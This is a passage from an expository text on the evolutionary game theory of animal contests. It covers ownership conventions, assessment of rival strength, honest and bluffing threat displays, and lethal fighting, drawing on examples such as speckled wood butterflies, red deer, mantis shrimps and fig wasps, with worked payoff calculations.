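They later allowed for mixtures of strategies and found that partial respect for ownership can evolve from none. As repeated meetings become more likely and fights more harmful, the population can pass through every degree of respect. This agrees with the model by Kokko and colleagues, which relies on the supply of empty territories instead of repeated meetings between the same animals.

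### Owners with a reputation

In these models, an intruder knows that it faces an owner but not how aggressive the owner is. In *Punish the thief*, Hinsch and Komdeur (2017) examined what happens when intruders can learn this by watching the owner or from experience. Their model covers resources that a thief can take in part, such as food in a territory, but not the takeover of a whole territory.

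If intruders can't tell owners apart, selection favors defense only when it saves the owner more than the owner loses by fighting. Suppose a thief takes 10 units of food whether or not the owner attacks, and the owner loses another 4 by attacking. Defense then saves nothing, so it should disappear. Selection would favor defense, however, if thieves could recognize owners and robbed a known aggressive owner in 20% of encounters but a known peaceful one in 80%. The peaceful owner would lose an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 units per encounter, and the aggressive owner 0.2 × (10 + 4) = 2.8.

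Thieves must also benefit from paying attention, which they do only if owners differ in aggression. Hinsch and Komdeur pointed out that age, condition and mutation will always make some owners more aggressive than others. Cautious thieves then do better than careless ones, and as caution spreads, aggression becomes more common among owners. Defense can therefore maintain ownership by deterring later thefts, even if it never stops one in progress.

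*Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) describes a strategy closer to Retaliator, in which animals respect each other's possessions but strike back if another animal doesn't. The strategy is stable between equally strong animals if they own similar amounts, but not if one owns far more than the other.

### The speckled wood butterfly

The most famous test of Bourgeois used the speckled wood butterfly. Males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait for females. When a second male appears, the two may fly up together in a short contest. In 1978 N. B. Davies published an experiment from Wytham Woods, near Oxford, titled "the resident always wins". As Leimar and McNamara describe it, Davies netted an owner and released him once another male had occupied the patch, and the new owner won every time.

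This looked like a pure convention, because a male that had won as owner lost as soon as another male had replaced him. The economist Herbert Gintis, quoted in Econlib (2013), considered it perhaps the most elegant and unambiguous test of the theory.

Later work did not support this. According to Leimar and McNamara, field observers found that when an owner left a patch voluntarily and another male moved in, the first owner usually won it back after an aerial contest. If the rule were that the current owner wins, the second male should have kept the patch.

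Researchers have proposed other reasons why residents win. One is temperature. A male that has been basking is warmer, which may make it a better flier, and a male released from a net may have cooled down. Another is that better fighters become residents. Kokko and colleagues report that Kemp and Wiklund tested the species again in a carefully controlled experiment in 2004 and found evidence that more aggressive males accumulate as residents. Kokko and colleagues also cite this study as a challenge to the temperature explanation.

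The third reason is motivation. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage. Males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it and were more likely to win. This result fits a war of attrition in which contestants value the prize differently.

Kokko and colleagues argued that Kemp and Wiklund's results also fit their own model, as a case in which intruders do not respect ownership. The males in that experiment always started a contest immediately, so intruders did not seem to defer to owners at all. Owners could still win most contests if the better fighters had already taken the territories. This reading is consistent with the data, so the best-known example of a convention may not be one.

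### Evidence from other animals

Kokko and colleagues also collected studies that tested the effects of both ownership and fighting ability. The list covers about 90 species, from sea urchins to elephant seals. Ownership had no effect in roughly a fifth of the entries, and fighting ability mattered more in most studies that compared the two.

Ownership had its strongest effects when the contestants were similar in size, when better fighters tended to become owners, and when holding the resource made an animal a better fighter, as a burrow does for some animals that defend it from inside. Only the first situation suggests that ownership settles contests by convention, and even there the effect may arise because owners value the resource more.

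Conventions are hard to detect because most researchers record who wins a fight, and if intruders respect ownership, there is no fight to record. In a study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish, 95% of encounters ended when the intruder retreated without fighting, and the analysis left these out. But an animal that retreats may only have been passing through, with no intention of challenging the owner.

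Kokko and colleagues recommended recording which animal starts a fight as well as which one wins. They also suggested testing pairs with a wide range of differences in strength and estimating how often owners would beat equally strong opponents. In two species of crayfish, owners started most fights even when they were smaller, which is better evidence of a difference in motivation than a record of who won.

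A later experiment with tawny dragons, an Australian lizard, controlled several of these factors. *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* reports that smaller residents were more likely to win than larger intruders, although the larger male won more often when neither was a resident. Residents were also more likely to start the fight. The experimenters controlled body temperature and diet, and their design ruled out the possibility that residents were better fighters to begin with.

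Even so, the paper rejected Bourgeois as an explanation because contests often escalated to wrestling. The residents' advantage could come from knowing the territory or having more to lose by giving it up. The wrestling rules out full respect for ownership, but not partial respect, in which owners always defend and some intruders challenge them. To distinguish partial respect from a difference in motivation, an experimenter would have to make the territory equally valuable to both males, which is hard when one of them has lived there.

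In their 2023 review, Leimar and McNamara concluded that owners usually win because they are better fighters or because they value what they hold more highly. This probably explains most recorded fights, but it is less certain for encounters in which the intruder leaves without a fight, because researchers have studied those much less.

### Experiments with people

Experiments can assign ownership at random, so it need not depend on strength or knowledge of the territory. In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2021) had people play Hawk-Dove over an asset and varied how one player came to possess it. Possession led players to coordinate on Bourgeois but never on anti-Bourgeois. They coordinated best when the possessor had earned the asset.

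If possession were an arbitrary label, it should work equally well however a player obtained it. Merit made a difference, which suggests that the players brought ideas about fairness or what people deserve to the experiment. As adults, they had also lived with property all their lives, so the experiment is good evidence that people use possession to avoid conflict but weak evidence about how such a rule first arises.

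### When animals choose whom to visit

Simulations avoid this problem because they can start with players that have no habits. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated populations of 20 to 2,000 learners over a million rounds. In each round, every learner chose another to visit, and the host and visitor played Hawk-Dove. Learners became more likely to repeat moves that had been rewarded, and they formed separate habits for hosting and visiting. They also learned whom to visit.

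When learners visited each other at random and the payoffs were the same for host and visitor, half the populations ended with Bourgeois and half with anti-Bourgeois, as the simple model predicts. When learners could choose whom to visit, anti-Bourgeois became by far the most common result. Bourgeois was more common only if the payoffs strongly favored it.

This happens because visitors seek out peaceful hosts. A learner that happens to play Dove as host attracts more visitors, and these visitors learn to play Hawk against it. It does badly when it fights them, so it becomes more likely to play Dove as host. When it visits another peaceful host, it learns to play Hawk. It now plays anti-Bourgeois, and the rest of the population soon learns to do the same.

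*Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) argues from these results that ownership should be much rarer than it is if it were only a convention. Ownership can be a convention when little is at stake, but it seldom evolves under those conditions. It becomes common when a great deal is at stake, but the paper concludes that it is then more than a convention, because holding the resource matters in itself.

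This is a serious objection to the idea that any visible label would do as well as ownership. It is a weaker objection to the model by Kokko and colleagues, because the hosts in the simulation give something up but are never driven from their homes, and none die or fail to breed for lack of a place to live. Foley and colleagues recognized that scarce territories could change the outcome, and compared their result to the custom of a host giving way to a guest, in which the host keeps the home.

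In both models, ownership can settle contests between equally strong animals without being an arbitrary label. In the model with deaths and vacancies, owners and floaters are equally strong and fight over the same territory, but a floater that avoids a fight can wait for a vacancy, while an owner that gives way loses the place it already has.

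## Displays and the assessment of strength

Two animals that settle a dispute by ownership do not need to know which of them is stronger. If they can find out, the weaker one often has a good reason to leave, because it avoids injury and gives up only a prize it would probably have lost anyway. Many displays seem to work this way, by showing both animals which of them would win a fight.

In 1974, Geoff Parker introduced resource-holding potential (RHP), the ability to win an all-out fight. In his foreword to Hardy and Briffa's *Animal Contests* (2013), he explains that he wanted a broader term than fighting ability, because an animal's hold on a resource depends on its size, strength, condition, weapons, position and experience.

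### When the weaker animal should leave

Parker reasoned that each animal can afford to lose only so much in a fight. Whichever would reach that point first should retreat before the fight starts. For fights that end in an injury, he assumed that animal A beats animal B with probability RHP_A/(RHP_A + RHP_B). With V = 40 and C = 100, a fight then has these average payoffs:

| RHP of the stronger relative to the weaker | Chance that the stronger wins | Payoff to the stronger | Payoff to the weaker |
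|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −30 | −30 |
| 1.5 | 60% | −16 | −44 |
| 2.5 | 71% | 0 | −60 |
| 4 | 80% | 12 | −72 |

An animal four times as strong as its rival gains by fighting even if the rival fights back, so the rival should leave. When the stronger animal is less than 2.5 times as strong, both animals lose on average by fighting, and strength alone does not determine which should leave. Maynard Smith and Parker called the rule "commonsense" if the weaker animal leaves and "paradoxical" if the stronger does, and found that both can be stable. For example, if weaker animals always attack, a stronger animal with a 60% chance of winning does better by leaving, which gives it 0, than by fighting, which gives it −16 on average. But when animals had imperfect information about each other, populations reached the commonsense rule from a wider range of starting points.

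If injuries are less serious, closely matched rivals have a reason to fight. With C = 30, both gain on average from fighting as long as the stronger has less than 4/3 of the weaker's RHP. Parker's 1974 model also counted the cost of searching for another resource, and he similarly concluded from it that fights should break out mainly between animals of similar strength.

### Strength and intention

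A large toad croaks more deeply than a small one because of the physics of sound production. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, uses this example to explain an index, a signal that is hard to fake because it depends on the body that produces it. He compares threats that any animal can make to a raised middle finger, which takes no more effort than a raised thumb and could have had the opposite meaning. According to *The Handicap Principle*, the biologist Magnus Enquist made the same distinction in 1985, between signals that vary because animals differ in ability and signals that vary because animals make different choices.

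Signals of strength are often indices, whereas signals of intention are usually cheap to fake. Early game theorists therefore doubted that animals would reveal their intentions at all. If a free threat made rivals leave, every animal would use it and rivals would learn nothing from it. (A visible rage that an animal cannot control might be an exception, which matters for the question of commitment.)

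Hurd reports that Peter Caryl's 1979 review of bird displays found that few threat displays were followed by an attack more than half the time. Later reviewers pointed out that threats do predict attacks, though weakly.

### The sequential assessment game

Enquist and Olof Leimar modeled the assessment of strength in 1983. In their sequential assessment game, two animals start out uncertain which is stronger. They interact repeatedly, for instance by pushing each other, and each exchange gives an animal a reading of the difference in strength, with some random error. The animal averages its readings and leaves when the average falls below a threshold.

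Early in a contest, an animal should leave only if it seems far weaker than its opponent, because a single unfavorable assessment is weak evidence. After many assessments, a small apparent disadvantage is enough reason to leave.

Suppose the typical error in a reading is one unit and an animal is weaker than its rival by half a unit. After one exchange, it has a 31% chance of judging itself stronger. This chance falls to 16% after four exchanges and 2% after sixteen. If the animal is weaker by only a tenth of a unit, the chance is still 34% after sixteen exchanges and takes 400 to fall to 2%. Each exchange uses energy and may cause an injury, so real animals will usually stop long before they are that certain.

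To see how this affects the length of contests, suppose, as a simplification, that every exchange has a clear winner and that an animal leaves once it has lost three more exchanges than it has won.

| Chance that the stronger wins an exchange | Average number of exchanges | Chance that the stronger wins the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal rivals) | 9.0 | 50% |
| 60% | 8.1 | 77% |
| 70% | 6.4 | 93% |
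| 80% | 4.8 | 98% |

Equal rivals fight longest, and when rivals are somewhat unequal, the weaker one sometimes wins. An animal committed never to leave would do badly in these contests. Against rivals that win 80% of exchanges, it would get three exchanges ahead and make its rival leave in only one contest in 64. The other 63 would go on until it collapsed. Its commitment would not deter its rivals, because they respond only to the results of the exchanges.

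Enquist, Leimar and others later extended the model to contests with several kinds of behavior. According to Leimar and McNamara, the extended model predicts that animals begin with displays that involve little effort or risk and reveal little, and that only well-matched opponents escalate to more demanding and informative behavior. Fights between males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala* broadly followed this pattern. But contests in some species have no clear phases, and Leimar and McNamara add that no model has conclusively explained why phases occur when they do.

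### Red deer

Red deer stags compete for groups of females during the autumn rut. Two rivals may roar at each other, then walk side by side, and finally lock antlers and push. Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon studied stags on the Scottish island of Rhum and proposed in 1979 that the roaring is an honest advertisement of fighting ability. A stag loses condition as the rut goes on, and its performance in roaring contests and parallel walks changes with its condition, so a rival can learn how strong the stag is that day. To get this information, the rival has to use energy to keep roaring too.

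In *The logical stag*, Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979) found that stags tended to avoid fighting opponents they were unlikely to beat, and fought most where they had most to gain.

Roars contain information about size as well as condition. Reby and McComb (2003) analyzed a large collection of roars from free-ranging stags, focusing on formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. A longer vocal tract produces lower formants, so low formants are hard for a small stag to fake. Experimenters have also played altered roars to stags over loudspeakers, with no rival in sight. According to *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0) to Assess Rivals?*, stags reacted more strongly to roars with lower formants, but changing the pitch had no detectable effect in a small sample. The playbacks show that stags notice a rival's size, but because a stronger reaction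 is not a retreat, they do not show that size settles the contest.

Clutton-Brock (1982), in *The Functions of Antlers*, found no conclusive evidence that stags judge each other by their antlers. Mature stags on Rhum did not consistently avoid rivals with larger antlers. In one enclosed group, an experimenter removed every stag's antlers, and the dominance order stayed the same. Antler size also stays constant during the rut while fighting ability changes, so a stag that relied on it would often misjudge its rivals. Leimar and McNamara cite a broader comparison in which animal weapons tend to start out small and dangerous and later evolve into large structures that rivals use to judge status. Both findings may be true, since Clutton-Brock's best evidence comes from a single species. In a recent model from *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, signals that also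 serve as weapons evolve to be larger than signals that only deceive.

Much fighting still occurs despite displays. Clutton-Brock reports that up to 6% of rutting stags on Rhum suffered a permanent injury each year, and about 25% showed some damage, including broken antlers. At a rate of 6% a year, a stag that ruts for five years has about a 27% chance of a permanent injury. Mule deer, one of the three examples Maynard Smith and Price used to introduce the puzzle of limited fighting, are also less restrained than they suggested. Valerius Geist watched 21 mature bucks for one season and found wounds on 19% of them.

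### Spiders with weights on their backs

To test whether rivals respond to a signal, an experimenter can change the signal without changing the signaler's strength. Funnel-web spiders fighting over a web vibrate it early in the fight, which reveals any difference in their mass, and the smaller spider then retreats. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, reports that gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner.

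The weight adds mass but no muscle, so the extra wins must come from a change in behavior. The natural explanation is that the rival feels a heavier opponent and leaves, but the weighted spider may also feel its own effect on the web and become bolder. Either way, the spiders settle the contest by a signal of mass. Maynard Smith's one-page account does not report the number of trials, so it shows that the effect occurs but not how reliable it is.

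### Why a cheap threat can be honest

Enquist's 1985 model concerns threats that do not themselves reduce an animal's fitness. Every animal is either strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not its opponent's. Both choose one of two signals at the same time. Each then attacks, flees, or waits and attacks only if the other stays. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) describes the model as Hawk-Dove with a free round of communication.

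In the honest strategy, strong animals give one signal (the threat) and weak animals give the other. Two animals fight if they give the same signal. If the signals differ, the weak animal leaves unharmed while the strong one waits.

A weak animal can bluff by giving the threat. It then takes the prize from other weak animals, but strong animals attack it as an equal. Suppose the prize is 40, half the animals are strong, and a fight between equals costs each of them 15 on average, so that each gains 20 − 15 = 5. A weak animal can expect the following:

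| | Meets a strong animal | Meets an honest weak animal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Bluffs, and a strong rival's attack costs it 100 | −100 | 40 | −30 |
| Bluffs, and a strong rival's attack costs it 30 | −30 | 40 | 5 |

Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, gives the general condition. When half the animals are strong, bluffing fails if

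C(1) − C(0) > V/2,

where C(1) is what a weak animal loses in a fight with a strong one and C(0) is what it loses in a fight with an equal. In the example, C(1) must be more than 35.

The result also depends on how common strong animals are. If C(1) is 100, bluffing becomes advantageous once strong animals make up less than about 26% of the population. Honesty also requires that bluffers be unable to escape an attack. If they could run from strong rivals unharmed, they would gain 20 on average, and displays would stop being honest.

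In this model, strong animals attack any opponent that gives the threat, because that opponent is probably about to attack them and attacking is their best reply. They therefore keep threats honest without needing to be committed types.

The threat must also take little fitness from the animal that makes it. Hurd found this in the game, contrary to many biologists' expectation that displays that reduce fitness more would be more reliable because only a strong animal could bear the loss. A strong animal gains less than a weak one by avoiding a fight, so it is less willing to give up fitness for a display that prevents one. If a strong animal loses 10 units of fitness by beating a weak opponent and more than 5 by making the threat, it does better to give the other signal and attack.

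#### How much bluffing can persist

Honest animals and bluffers can also coexist. Suppose a strong rival's attack costs a weak animal only 30, and that bluffers fight any opponent that also gives the threat. Bluffing pays while it is rare. As it spreads, bluffers run into each other more often and take fewer easy prizes. The two kinds of weak animal do equally well when one weak animal in six bluffs, at which point one threat in seven is false. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

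Researchers dispute whether evolution would lead to such a mixture. Számadó had found such mixtures in earlier work, but when Hamblin and Hurd ran simulations from random or nearly random starting populations, no signaling evolved, honest or otherwise. Another group then objected that Számadó's models had allowed only eight strategies. In 2017 he repeated the simulations with the full set of strategies and found that both honest signaling and stable bluffing evolved readily. Both were more likely to evolve when the population began with a few strategies than with a random assortment. In theory, then, honest threats can last once animals use them, but it is less clear how they first evolve.

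*Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* provides some direct evidence that animals punish false signals. Researchers altered a facial stripe in a cooperative fish. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with paler stripes received 1.5 times as much. Enquist's model would not predict the second result if a pale stripe simply signaled weakness. The fish may attack any individual whose appearance does not match its behavior.

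### Bluffing mantis shrimps

The best-known bluffers are mantis shrimps, crustaceans that live in cavities in shallow tropical water and strike hard enough to break crab shells. They threaten rivals by raising the head and spreading their striking limbs. After a mantis shrimp molts, its skeleton is soft for a while, and it can neither strike effectively nor survive being struck.

Roy Caldwell and Rick Steger discovered that these animals threaten opponents even when molting has left them soft. According to the University of Rochester, Eldridge Adams then watched hundreds of confrontations in Panama in a species about two inches long. The animals relied on threats most when they had just molted. These threats often drove opponents away, although an opponent that attacked would easily have killed them.

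Adams and Mike Mesterton-Gibbons built a model in which one animal chooses whether to threaten and the other decides how to respond. Threatening makes the animal more vulnerable if its opponent attacks, but otherwise has no downside. They showed that threats can continue to work even though both the strongest and the weakest animals use them. Hurd (1997) objected that such one-way models do not apply to contests in which both sides signal. The objection has less force for mantis shrimps, because an occupant often threatens and an intruder decides whether to continue.

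Bluffing lasts because an intruder cannot tell a soft opponent from a hard one. Suppose the intruder would gain 40 by attacking a bluffer and lose 100 by attacking an animal that can back up its threat. It should retreat unless more than five in seven threats are bluffs. Threats can therefore be false quite often and still be worth heeding, especially if opponents are dangerous. Hurd's 2010 article compares this to a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit and people treat every $20 bill as worth $19.

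Mantis shrimps also assess each other in longer contests. *Mantis shrimp use ritualized sparring as an aggressive signal in escalated contests* describes sparring in the same species, in which opponents strike each other's armored tail plates. Sparring made up 66% of all behavior when opponents were the same length and 38% when experimenters paired them at random. One defensive posture predicted which animal would retreat. A soft animal can show little strength in such a contest, so bluffing can work only if the opponent leaves before sparring begins.

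### How often animals assess their rivals

Longer fights between well-matched rivals do not prove that animals assess each other's strength, though biologists long thought they did. Suppose every animal has a personal limit, stronger animals have higher limits, and none pays any attention to its rival. A fight between animals with limits of two and ten minutes would end after two, when the weaker one leaves, while a fight between animals with limits of nine and ten would last nine. Closely matched fights would still last longer on average, because their losers are stronger. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* credits Taylor and Elwood with exposing this error and proposing a better test.

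One way to test whether animals assess each other is to relate the length of contests to the strength of winners and losers separately. If animals follow only their own limits, as in the war of attrition, contests should last longer when the loser is stronger, while the winner's strength should make no difference. If they assess each other, a stronger winner should also make the contest shorter, because the loser sees sooner that it is outmatched. However, even without assessment, a stronger winner may end a fight sooner by hitting harder and so bringing the loser to its limit.

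Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, applied this test to 36 species. In the 22 species that fight with weapons, stronger losers lasted longer but the winner's strength had no consistent effect, which suggests that most of these animals follow their own limits. The researchers had expected these animals to assess each other, since they have the most to lose by staying too long. Of the 14 species with less dangerous contests, five seemed to rely on their own condition, five seemed to assess the rival, and four fitted neither pattern.

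These results are a serious problem for the view that animals usually assess each other's strength, and the sequential assessment game now seems less general than its reputation suggests. Massote and colleagues think the reason may be that weapons evolve where losing a contest means losing most chances to breed, so animals fight on even against stronger opponents.

But the test may miss assessment that happens early. Massote and colleagues note that in some species animals assess each other before they make contact, then follow their own limits once they start using their weapons. The length of the whole contest can hide the first stage, and if a weaker animal leaves at the first roar, researchers may not count the encounter as a contest. Results also varied widely between samples, so the average for armed species does not describe every one of them.

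### The fights that remain

Displays prevent the most injuries when rivals differ greatly in strength and can see or hear the difference. They help least when rivals are evenly matched or when strength is hidden, as it is in a freshly molted mantis shrimp. How much fighting remains therefore depends on how often rivals are clearly unequal. Suppose animals with V = 40 and C = 100 settle every clearly unequal contest by display and play Hawk-Dove in the rest. If half their contests are clearly unequal, both sides escalate in 8% of all contests. If only a tenth are, the figure is 14%, close to the 16% that Hawk-Dove predicts without assessment.

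Evenly matched contests may be common, because animals often choose opponents like themselves. Clutton-Brock notes that in Geist's study of mountain sheep, rams tended to interact with rams in the same class of horn size. Each ram avoids hopeless fights this way, but displays are worst at settling the evenly matched contests that remain.

An animal much stronger than its rival does not need a commitment to fight, because it would gain by fighting if the rival stayed. Between near equals, a fight would leave both worse off on average, and a display of strength gives neither a clear reason to yield. These are the contests where a commitment to escalate could change the outcome, provided the rival can recognize it.

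## When selection favors lethal fighting

Displays can settle a contest because a weaker animal that leaves can compete again, as a stag can the next week or the next year. Animals with no later chance to compete often fight until one of them dies. Most exceptions to limited fighting can be explained by what biologists call the value of the future, the number of offspring an animal can still expect if it leaves the contest alive.

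An animal that dies in a fight loses only the offspring it would otherwise have gone on to have. This sets an upper limit on C, the loss of fitness from defeat in an escalated fight, so an animal with little future reproduction ahead of it has a low C, however deadly the fight.

### The 1990 model of fatal fighting

Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, extended their sequential assessment game so that a contest can end in death as well as retreat. An animal that stays therefore risks its future for a chance at the prize. Severe injury and death become common once the prize is worth about as much as the rest of the contestant's life, or more.

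A simplified version without the repeated exchanges shows why. Let F be the number of offspring an animal can expect if it leaves, and V the number that winning would add. If it fights to the death and wins with probability p, it can expect p(V + F), because a winner gains the prize and also keeps its future. Leaving brings F. The animal gains by fighting only if

p > F/(V + F).

Death costs the loser F, so C = F in the Hawk-Dove game. With V = 40:

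| Offspring expected after leaving (F) | Chance of winning needed to justify a fight to the death | Share of Hawks in the Hawk-Dove game |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 10% |
| 100 | 71% | 40% |
| 40 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 20% | 100% |
| 0 | Any chance at all | 100% |

When F is 100, two rivals cannot both have a 71% chance of winning, so at least one of them does better by leaving. When F is 40, equal rivals break even. When F is below 40, both can gain on average from a fight to the death. If F is 10, an animal should fight even a rival three times as strong, because Parker's formula gives the weaker animal a 25% chance of winning.

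Assessment also becomes less useful as F falls. An animal with F = 10 should leave only if it is convinced that its chance of winning is below 20%, and it may die before it has gathered enough evidence to be convinced. At F = 0, leaving is never the better choice, whatever the animal learns about its rival. The 1990 model therefore predicts that animals will assess their rivals when the prize is modest and fight without assessing them when the prize is very valuable.

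An animal with no future gains nothing by yielding, so fighting on is its best choice at every moment. It can therefore fight to the death without being a committed type, which means that a fatal fight, like a long war of attrition, isn't evidence of commitment.

Leimar and McNamara think this work essentially settled when to expect dangerous fighting. In their view, an animal's life history determines how much it stands to lose by fighting, and threats of retaliation are not crucial. Maynard Smith and Price had already found that Hawk becomes stable if retreat is as bad as injury, but they treated this as a special case.

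Retaliation still matters, because an attacker risks nothing if its victims never strike back. But if Retaliators settle their own disputes by a war of attrition, they keep out Hawks only while C is greater than V. Whether retaliation is enough of a deterrent then depends on life history.

Male bowl and doily spiders fight over females' webs, which are hard to find and therefore worth a lot to a male. Leimar and McNamara report that researchers have also successfully fitted a version of the model to these contests, including its predictions about whether a contest would end in a lethal injury or a retreat.

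### The desperado effect

A low value of the future need not come from a short life. Grafen showed that respect for ownership can itself leave some animals with almost nothing to lose. His argument has four steps:

1. If every animal respects ownership, an owner keeps its territory for a long time, so a territory is worth a great deal.
2. An animal without a territory can breed only if it finds a vacancy. If vacancies are rare, an animal that always retreats will probably never breed.
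3. C is the difference between retreating and fighting and losing. Since retreat leads to almost no offspring, even death takes away almost nothing, and C falls toward zero.
4. Bourgeois, the strategy of fighting as owner and retreating as intruder, is stable only while V is less than C. Once C is lower than V, intruders that fight leave more offspring than intruders that retreat, and the convention unravels.

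Suppose an unchallenged territory owner can expect 40 offspring, and a homeless animal has a 5% chance of ever finding a vacancy. The homeless animal can then expect 0.05 × 40 = 2 offspring if it never fights. Winning a territory would add 38, while death would take away 2. It therefore gains by fighting to the death if its chance of winning is above 5%.

The payoffs are very different in a population that ignores ownership. A new owner will soon lose its territory, so the territory might be worth only 20 offspring. A loser that survives has a good chance of winning another territory, so it might still expect 15. Winning adds 5 offspring and death takes away 15, so an intruder should attack only if its chance of winning is above 75%. Both sets of numbers are invented to illustrate why Grafen objected to treating V and C as fixed. Respect for ownership raises V and lowers C, and both changes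 favor intruders that attack owners.

The argument requires that territories last for some time, that animals need one to breed, and that vacancies are rare. Small departures from these conditions make only a small difference.

Grafen thought that the speckled wood butterfly violated all three. A patch of sunlight may disappear within two hours, new patches keep forming, and some mating probably happens elsewhere. A male that gives way therefore loses little, so respect for ownership could be stable in this species, although the evidence that these butterflies show it has since weakened. Grafen made a similar point about Maynard Smith's example of male lions that respect each other's possession of a female in heat. Access to females is vital to a male lion, but each contest is over only one female. Pure respect for ownership can therefore be stable only when a contest is not very important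 to the animals.

Selection can favor lethal fighting even when one animal is much stronger than the other. The homeless animal in the first example should attack even if the owner roars loudly enough to show that it would win nine fights in ten. Grafen concluded that owners of long-term territories must actually fight to keep them, and that the total fitness lost in this fighting should be roughly proportional to the number of animals without territories.

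He also explained why such a population might look peaceful. A homeless animal must approach many territories to find out which are vacant and which have weak owners, and it usually leaves each one as soon as it has found out. An observer would record a long series of wins by owners and perhaps miss the one serious fight at the end.

Kokko and colleagues replied that fighting itself makes waiting worth more, because it kills some of the competitors and leaves more vacancies for each survivor.

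### Divisive asymmetries

Grafen extended the argument from ownership to any difference that animals might use to settle contests. He called such an asymmetry divisive if respecting it means that some individuals will, from some point in their lives, always be on the losing side.

Age is not divisive if the older animal always wins. A young animal loses now but can win once it is old, so dying in a fight would forfeit the offspring it could have had later. For example, a young animal with a 50% chance of reaching an age at which it can expect 40 offspring would forfeit an expected 20. The opposite rule, under which the younger animal wins, is divisive, because an aging animal's prospects only get worse.

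Adult size can be divisive because it is often fixed. If the larger animal always wins, the smallest adult will lose every contest for the rest of its life. If only winners breed, it loses nothing by fighting, however poor its chances. But if small animals can breed some other way, such as by sneaking matings while larger males are busy, fighting puts their future breeding at risk, so they have a reason to give way.

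Displays of strength can therefore settle a contest when the loser has other opportunities, but they can't do so reliably when the same animals would lose every time and never breed.

### Fig wasps

Fig wasps develop inside figs, and in many species the males are wingless and never leave the fig where they hatched. They compete there for the females, which fly away after mating. Science News' *Fighting like an animal doesn’t always mean a duel to the death* describes males with large, scissor-like mouthparts that decapitate as many rivals as they can. The last male alive can mate with all the remaining females.

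However, not every fight between male fig wasps is fatal. For *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp*, Moore, Obbard and colleagues (2008) cut open figs collected around Brisbane and watched the males under a microscope. They scored each injury from half a point for a damaged antenna to eight points for a head or abdomen more than half severed, and counted a total of eight or more as life-threatening.

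In 18 observed fights of the first species, *Sycoscapter* sp. A, eight losers (44%) suffered life-threatening injuries and no winner was hurt. Losers had worse injuries when there were more females per competitor in the fig, as expected if a more valuable prize leads to harder fighting. But longer fights also produced worse injuries, and fight length explained the data equally well.

In the second species, *Philotrypesis* sp. B, only four of 36 losers (11%) had life-threatening injuries, and fights were shorter when there were more competitors. These males tended to attack much smaller rivals, and only six of the fights were over a particular mating. Moore and colleagues think the males were removing future competitors. This would explain why fights were longer when there were fewer competitors, since removing one rival out of two improves a male's prospects much more than removing one out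 of ten.

Moore and colleagues then compared all six fig wasp species for which they had information about how males fight:

| Species | Females per fig | Males per fig | Females per male | What males do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycoscapter* sp. A | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Fight without assessing rivals |
| *Philotrypesis* sp. A | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | Retreat if unlikely to win |
| *Philotrypesis* sp. B | 7.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | Attack weaker rivals |
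| *Idarnes* sp. 1 | 16.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 | Retreat if unlikely to win |
| *Idarnes* sp. 2 | 14.3 | 6.9 | 2.1 | Retreat if unlikely to win |
| *Idarnes* sp. 3 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 1.0 | Retreat if unlikely to win |

The species that fights without assessment has the fewest females per fig, as the 1990 model would predict. One female represents about a quarter of all possible matings for a *Sycoscapter* male but only 6 or 7% for an *Idarnes* male, so the *Idarnes* male has more to gain by staying alive. This support is weak because *Philotrypesis* sp. A has almost as few females per fig and does assess rivals, and because the pattern disappears if one counts females per male.

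*Mortal combat and competition for oviposition sites in female pollinating fig wasps* (Dunn, Jandér and colleagues, 2015) cites better evidence from a broader comparison, in which injuries were more severe in species with few available females. Males did not fight less when they were more closely related, though kin selection might suggest they would. A male that spares his brother in a closed fig still has to compete with him for the same females.

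This comparison seems to conflict with the *Sycoscapter* result, in which injuries were worse when there were more females per competitor, but both may be right. Within a single fig, extra females increase what a male gains by driving off his rivals. Across species, a shortage of females reduces the matings he can expect if he leaves a fight. Either change makes winning more valuable relative to his future matings.

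#### Females that kill each other

Dunn and colleagues discovered lethal fighting between females of a Brazilian fig wasp of the genus *Pegoscapus*. A mated female crawls into a fig through a passage so tight that it usually tears off her wings. She then lays her eggs one at a time in the flowers inside. She lives less than 48 hours as an adult and will almost certainly never enter another fig, so each flower a rival uses may reduce her lifetime number of offspring.

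The researchers opened figs that wasps had entered naturally. In the 15 figs with at least two females, they found 84 dead females, of which 51 had injuries and 31 had been decapitated. No female that had been alone in a fig had comparable injuries. Decapitated wasps still contained an average of 94 eggs, compared with 43 in injured wasps that had not been decapitated, so killing a rival leaves more flowers for the survivor.

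Dunn and colleagues also put 28 pairs of females into figs and watched each pair for 90 minutes. Twenty-two pairs fought, and in 20 of these one wasp killed the other. The wasps ignored each other until one began to lay eggs. The first to lay won 18 of the 22 fights, and size had no detectable effect on the outcome.

The first wasp to lay resembles an owner, but the other doesn't give way to her. Grafen's argument predicts this, because a female that gave way would have nowhere else to lay. The advantage of laying first may come from surprise, or from learning before the other wasp that the flowers are suitable for eggs.

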